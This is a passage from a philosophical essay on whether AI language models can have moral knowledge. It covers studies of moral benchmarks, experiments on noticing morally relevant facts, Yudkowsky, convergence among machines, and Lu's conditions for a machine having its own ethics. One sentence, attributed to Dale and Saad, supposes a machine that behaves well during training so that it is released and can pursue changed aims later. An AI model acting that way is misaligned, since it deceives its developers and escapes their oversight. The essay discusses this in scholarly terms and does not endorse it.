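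The method worked less well on judging which of two situations was more pleasant, a task meant to test utilitarian reasoning. The smaller Llama model improved only from 52% to 60% on this task, while another model went from 67% to 96% on everyday moral questions.

The researchers conclude that base models have "latent moral reasoning capacities". The capacities are latent because developers had not trained the models to use them, but they are not innate. The models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, and before that they could presumably only have guessed. The test claims came from published collections, so some may have been in that writing.

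The scores also measure agreement with people, and the Norm Bank's creators present it as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard of what is right. A search for consistent labels cannot distinguish a true moral code from a consistent false one. If a model had read only raiders' writing, the same method would presumably have produced the raiders' code.

A further test by Alizadeh and colleagues shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a moral mistake. The test, adapted from the earlier Delphi experiment, combines 38 statements about human rights with 213 descriptions of people to check whether a model affirms the same rights for everyone. Base models failed about 12% of the time, chatbots about 10%, and the new method 4.1%. The models made fewer errors when a statement said poor people *should* have the right to own property than when it said they *do* have it. Rejecting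 the second statement may reflect bias against the poor, or the fact that many poor people lack this right in practice.

### Noticing what matters

Most tests give a model a short story that contains little except the morally important facts. Kilov and colleagues suspected that this makes the task too easy, because in ordinary life people have to pick out those facts for themselves. They tested this in two experiments.

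The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. Six language models and 22 members of the public gave answers on which features of a story mattered morally, how much each one mattered and why, what conclusion to draw, and what further information would help. The experimenters chose the best human answer to each story but used each model's first answer, which gave the humans an advantage. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told which were human. The questions referred to both people and models as "participants".

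In this experiment, the judges did not rate any model significantly below the members of the public on any of the five tasks. Four of the six models were significantly better at picking out what mattered, but the lead was modest. Based on its score, the best model, GPT-4o, would beat the human answer about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection and removed morally loaded words, so that the important facts lay among irrelevant ones. They also recruited professional philosophers. Three of the six models were significantly worse than members of the public at picking out the important facts. The lowest score, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, implies that its answer would win about 41% of the time, although it had been slightly ahead in the first experiment. Two models were also worse at weighing the facts. None differed reliably from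 the public in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

A model may therefore discuss a moral problem well once someone has described it, but be worse at noticing one itself. This matters for moral knowledge because someone who doesn't notice a lost child in a noisy station never considers whether to help.

The experiments do not show exactly why the models did worse. The second used different stories and different human answers, and its judges were mostly British, whereas most judges in the first lived in North America. GPT-4o rewrote the new stories and was also one of the models tested. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

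It is also unclear how well the judges could recognise good moral reasoning, since they did not rate the philosophers above other people on any task. Philosophers may be no better at everyday moral problems, or the judges may have been unable to tell when they were. If the judges could not tell, they could not recognise better reasoning in the models' answers either.

### Starting from nothing

A machine that learned morality only from people would depend on what people already know. Some hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out moral truths by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, once shared this hope. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), he recalls that in 1999 he thought he knew nothing about morality, and that for all he knew it might require the extinction of humanity. He expected a superintelligent machine to find the answer through its intelligence.

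He came to think this was a mistake. To look for moral truths, the machine would need a procedure for finding them. If it had none, it would need a procedure for finding one, and so on. At each stage it would also need a reason to think its procedure was more likely to give the right answer than a Ouija board. A mind with no starting point, which he calls a "ghost of perfect emptiness", could not begin. It also would not mean anything by the word "right", since nothing would count for or against calling an act right.

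The argument resembles McKay's claim that moral reflection must start from some idea of what makes acts wrong. It is a good objection to the view that intelligence alone, without any understanding of the subject, would lead to morality. But a mind without procedures could not discover arithmetic either. A rationalist can accept that a reasoner needs rules of inference and an understanding of moral words, and still hold that these are enough to discover basic moral truths.

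The starting point also doesn't have to be inborn. A language model gets one from the text it is trained on, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out moral reasoning by such a model. It suggests only that the model would be continuing a human inquiry rather than beginning a new one.

Yudkowsky concludes that "right" refers to something our own brains would recognise as right. He thinks we can use some intuitions to criticise others, but cannot throw them all out at once. A strict realist cannot accept this account of what "right" means, because she thinks everyone's brain could be wrong. One reader of the essay objected that an intuition found in our DNA is just as arbitrary as a stone tablet that says "Thou shalt murder". Koon's aliens, whose brains led them to believe that lead deposits were forbidden ground, illustrate this objection.

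### When machines agree

If capable reasoners tend to discover moral truths, they should eventually agree. Lu suggests that if some moral claims are true for everyone, people and machines might converge on some moral judgements, because both can test their judgements against reasons and counterexamples. But agreement is good evidence of truth only if those who agree reached their views independently.

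Suppose that a moral claim has an even chance of being true, and that each of five machines has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. If they judge independently and all judge it true, the odds in its favour are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of nearly 99%. If all five just repeat the same book, their agreement counts as a single judgement and the probability is 70%. If the claim would have been in the book whether or not it was true, their agreement is no evidence for it and the probability remains 50%.

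Language models trained on much the same human writing are closer to the machines that repeat a book. Their agreement that slavery is wrong mostly reflects agreement among recent writers. The 70% figure is also invented, and nobody could measure the true figure without an independent way to check moral answers.

Models do not always agree in their moral judgments. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey by MINT Lab, the research group most of Kilov's team belong to, describes a study in which Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested seven models on more than 10,000 personal disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement between models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared them in 86.9%.

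These differences don't show that there is no moral truth. Developers train their models differently, and a company that wants a friendly product may end up with one that rarely blames the user. According to MINT Lab, another study found that models trained on English tended to emphasise personal autonomy, while models trained on Chinese put more weight on family and social harmony. If the models get their values from their training, both their disagreements and their agreements are evidence about that training.

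Agreement among machines would be stronger evidence if it went against what they had read. If several machines with very different designs and training had learned about morality only from the writings of raiders, and all came to condemn raiding after thinking about it, imitation could not explain their agreement. A sceptic could still suggest that the machines had discovered only that cooperation is useful to almost any intelligent being. The best evidence would probably be the machines' arguments, since people could judge the reasons for themselves instead of relying on how many machines agree.

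People might not be able to follow a machine's moral arguments. Lu imagines machines whose moral thinking is as far beyond ours as ours is beyond that of ants. If there are objective moral truths, such machines may be more likely than we are to find them. They might also be badly wrong, and we would have no way to tell whether they were right.

### When a machine's ethics would be its own

Lu asks when a machine would have an ethics of its own, instead of one people imposed on it. He sets three conditions. The machine must be able to work out which moral principles it should follow, not just apply principles it has been given. It must intend to do what is right according to those principles. And it must be able to examine its principles and revise them when it finds an inconsistency.

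Lu compares two game-playing machines. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on enormous amounts of calculation and on human-written rules for evaluating positions. AlphaGo and its successors learned the board game Go partly by playing against themselves, and they found strategies that professional players then studied and copied. Lu thinks it is natural to say that AlphaGo understands Go. Similarly, if a machine developed new moral principles that people could learn from, the best explanation might be that it had an ethics of its own.

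He says that current language models do not meet the conditions, but does not test this. His main reason is that they produce moral judgements by predicting the next word. This is hard to reconcile with his own view that what matters is what a system can do, not how it does it. If a model could derive principles and revise them, doing so by predicting words should not count against it.

The comparison with Go is also limited. AlphaGo could test whether a new strategy was good because the rules of Go determine who wins, but a machine that invented a new moral principle would have no such test.

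Having an ethics of one's own is also different from having moral knowledge. A child who believes cruelty is wrong because her mother said so may know it, even though she did not work it out herself. The raider could think hard about his code, revise it and sincerely follow it, and still be wrong to kill the man guarding the grain. A machine that met all three of Lu's conditions could be wrong in the same way.

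### Knowing what is right and doing it

A machine that knew moral truths might not act on them. Motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation to avoid it. Externalists think that a person could make the judgement and not care. In a machine, judgement and motivation seem easy to separate. An engineer could build a machine that labelled frauds accurately and use it to find the most profitable fraud.

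Kilov and colleagues cite research suggesting that models can discuss moral ideas well without applying them consistently when they make decisions. In a 2021 study described by MINT Lab, researchers connected moral judgements to the choices of artificial agents, and this reduced the agents' immoral behaviour by 39% without making them worse at their tasks.

Good behaviour does not show that a machine has moral knowledge either. A self-driving car avoids pedestrians because engineers designed it to, and it does not need a view on whether hitting them is wrong. Dale and Saad add that a machine whose values had changed might keep behaving well during training so that its developers would release it and it could pursue its new aims later. Such a machine's actions would not be the best evidence of what it thinks, although Locke thought this was true of people.

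### What a machine's success shows about children

Some language models seem to have learned from text to distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, a distinction that Mikhail argues children could not learn from the evidence available to them. According to MINT Lab, Fränken and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude 2 drew this distinction roughly as people do, and judged harm as a means less permissible. As far as anyone knows, nobody built a moral grammar into these models.

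This weakens the claim that *no* learner could acquire such a distinction without inborn moral principles, but it does not show that children acquire it by learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about grammar, calling the success of language models a "possibility proof". Their success shows that the information is in the text, but a child may not be able to extract it the same way.

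One reason is that children get far less language than models do. The entry cites an estimate that children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year, so even a child in a talkative family would hear only about 70 million words in ten years. Recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ten trillion is more than 100,000 times 70 million.

Models and children also learn from different content. A model's training text probably includes many discussions of trolley cases and explanations of the doctrine of double effect, which few parents mention to a three-year-old. But children can see an angry face and hear another child cry. If Heyes is right that adults unintentionally reveal their morality through their reactions, a child at home may get evidence that a model trained only on text does not.

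Researchers who study grammar have made the comparison between models and children fairer. Some train models on only 10 million or 100 million tokens. Others remove every example of a particular construction from the training text and test whether the model still learns it. A similar experiment on morality would train a model on about as much everyday speech as a child hears, with every explicit discussion of means and side effects removed. If the model still drew Mikhail's distinction, that would be a much stronger challenge to nativism.

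Even then, the model might not have learned what people know. According to the entry, the argument about grammar concerns the rules in a speaker's head, and two learners could produce the same sentences by following different rules. A model could likewise match people's verdicts on trolley cases by relying on features of the wording that people ignore.

None of these experiments would show whether the distinction matters morally. If the utilitarians who reject it are right, a model that learned it from us has learned our mistake. The same kind of network could presumably learn the utilitarian view from utilitarian writings, or the raiders' code from the raiders.
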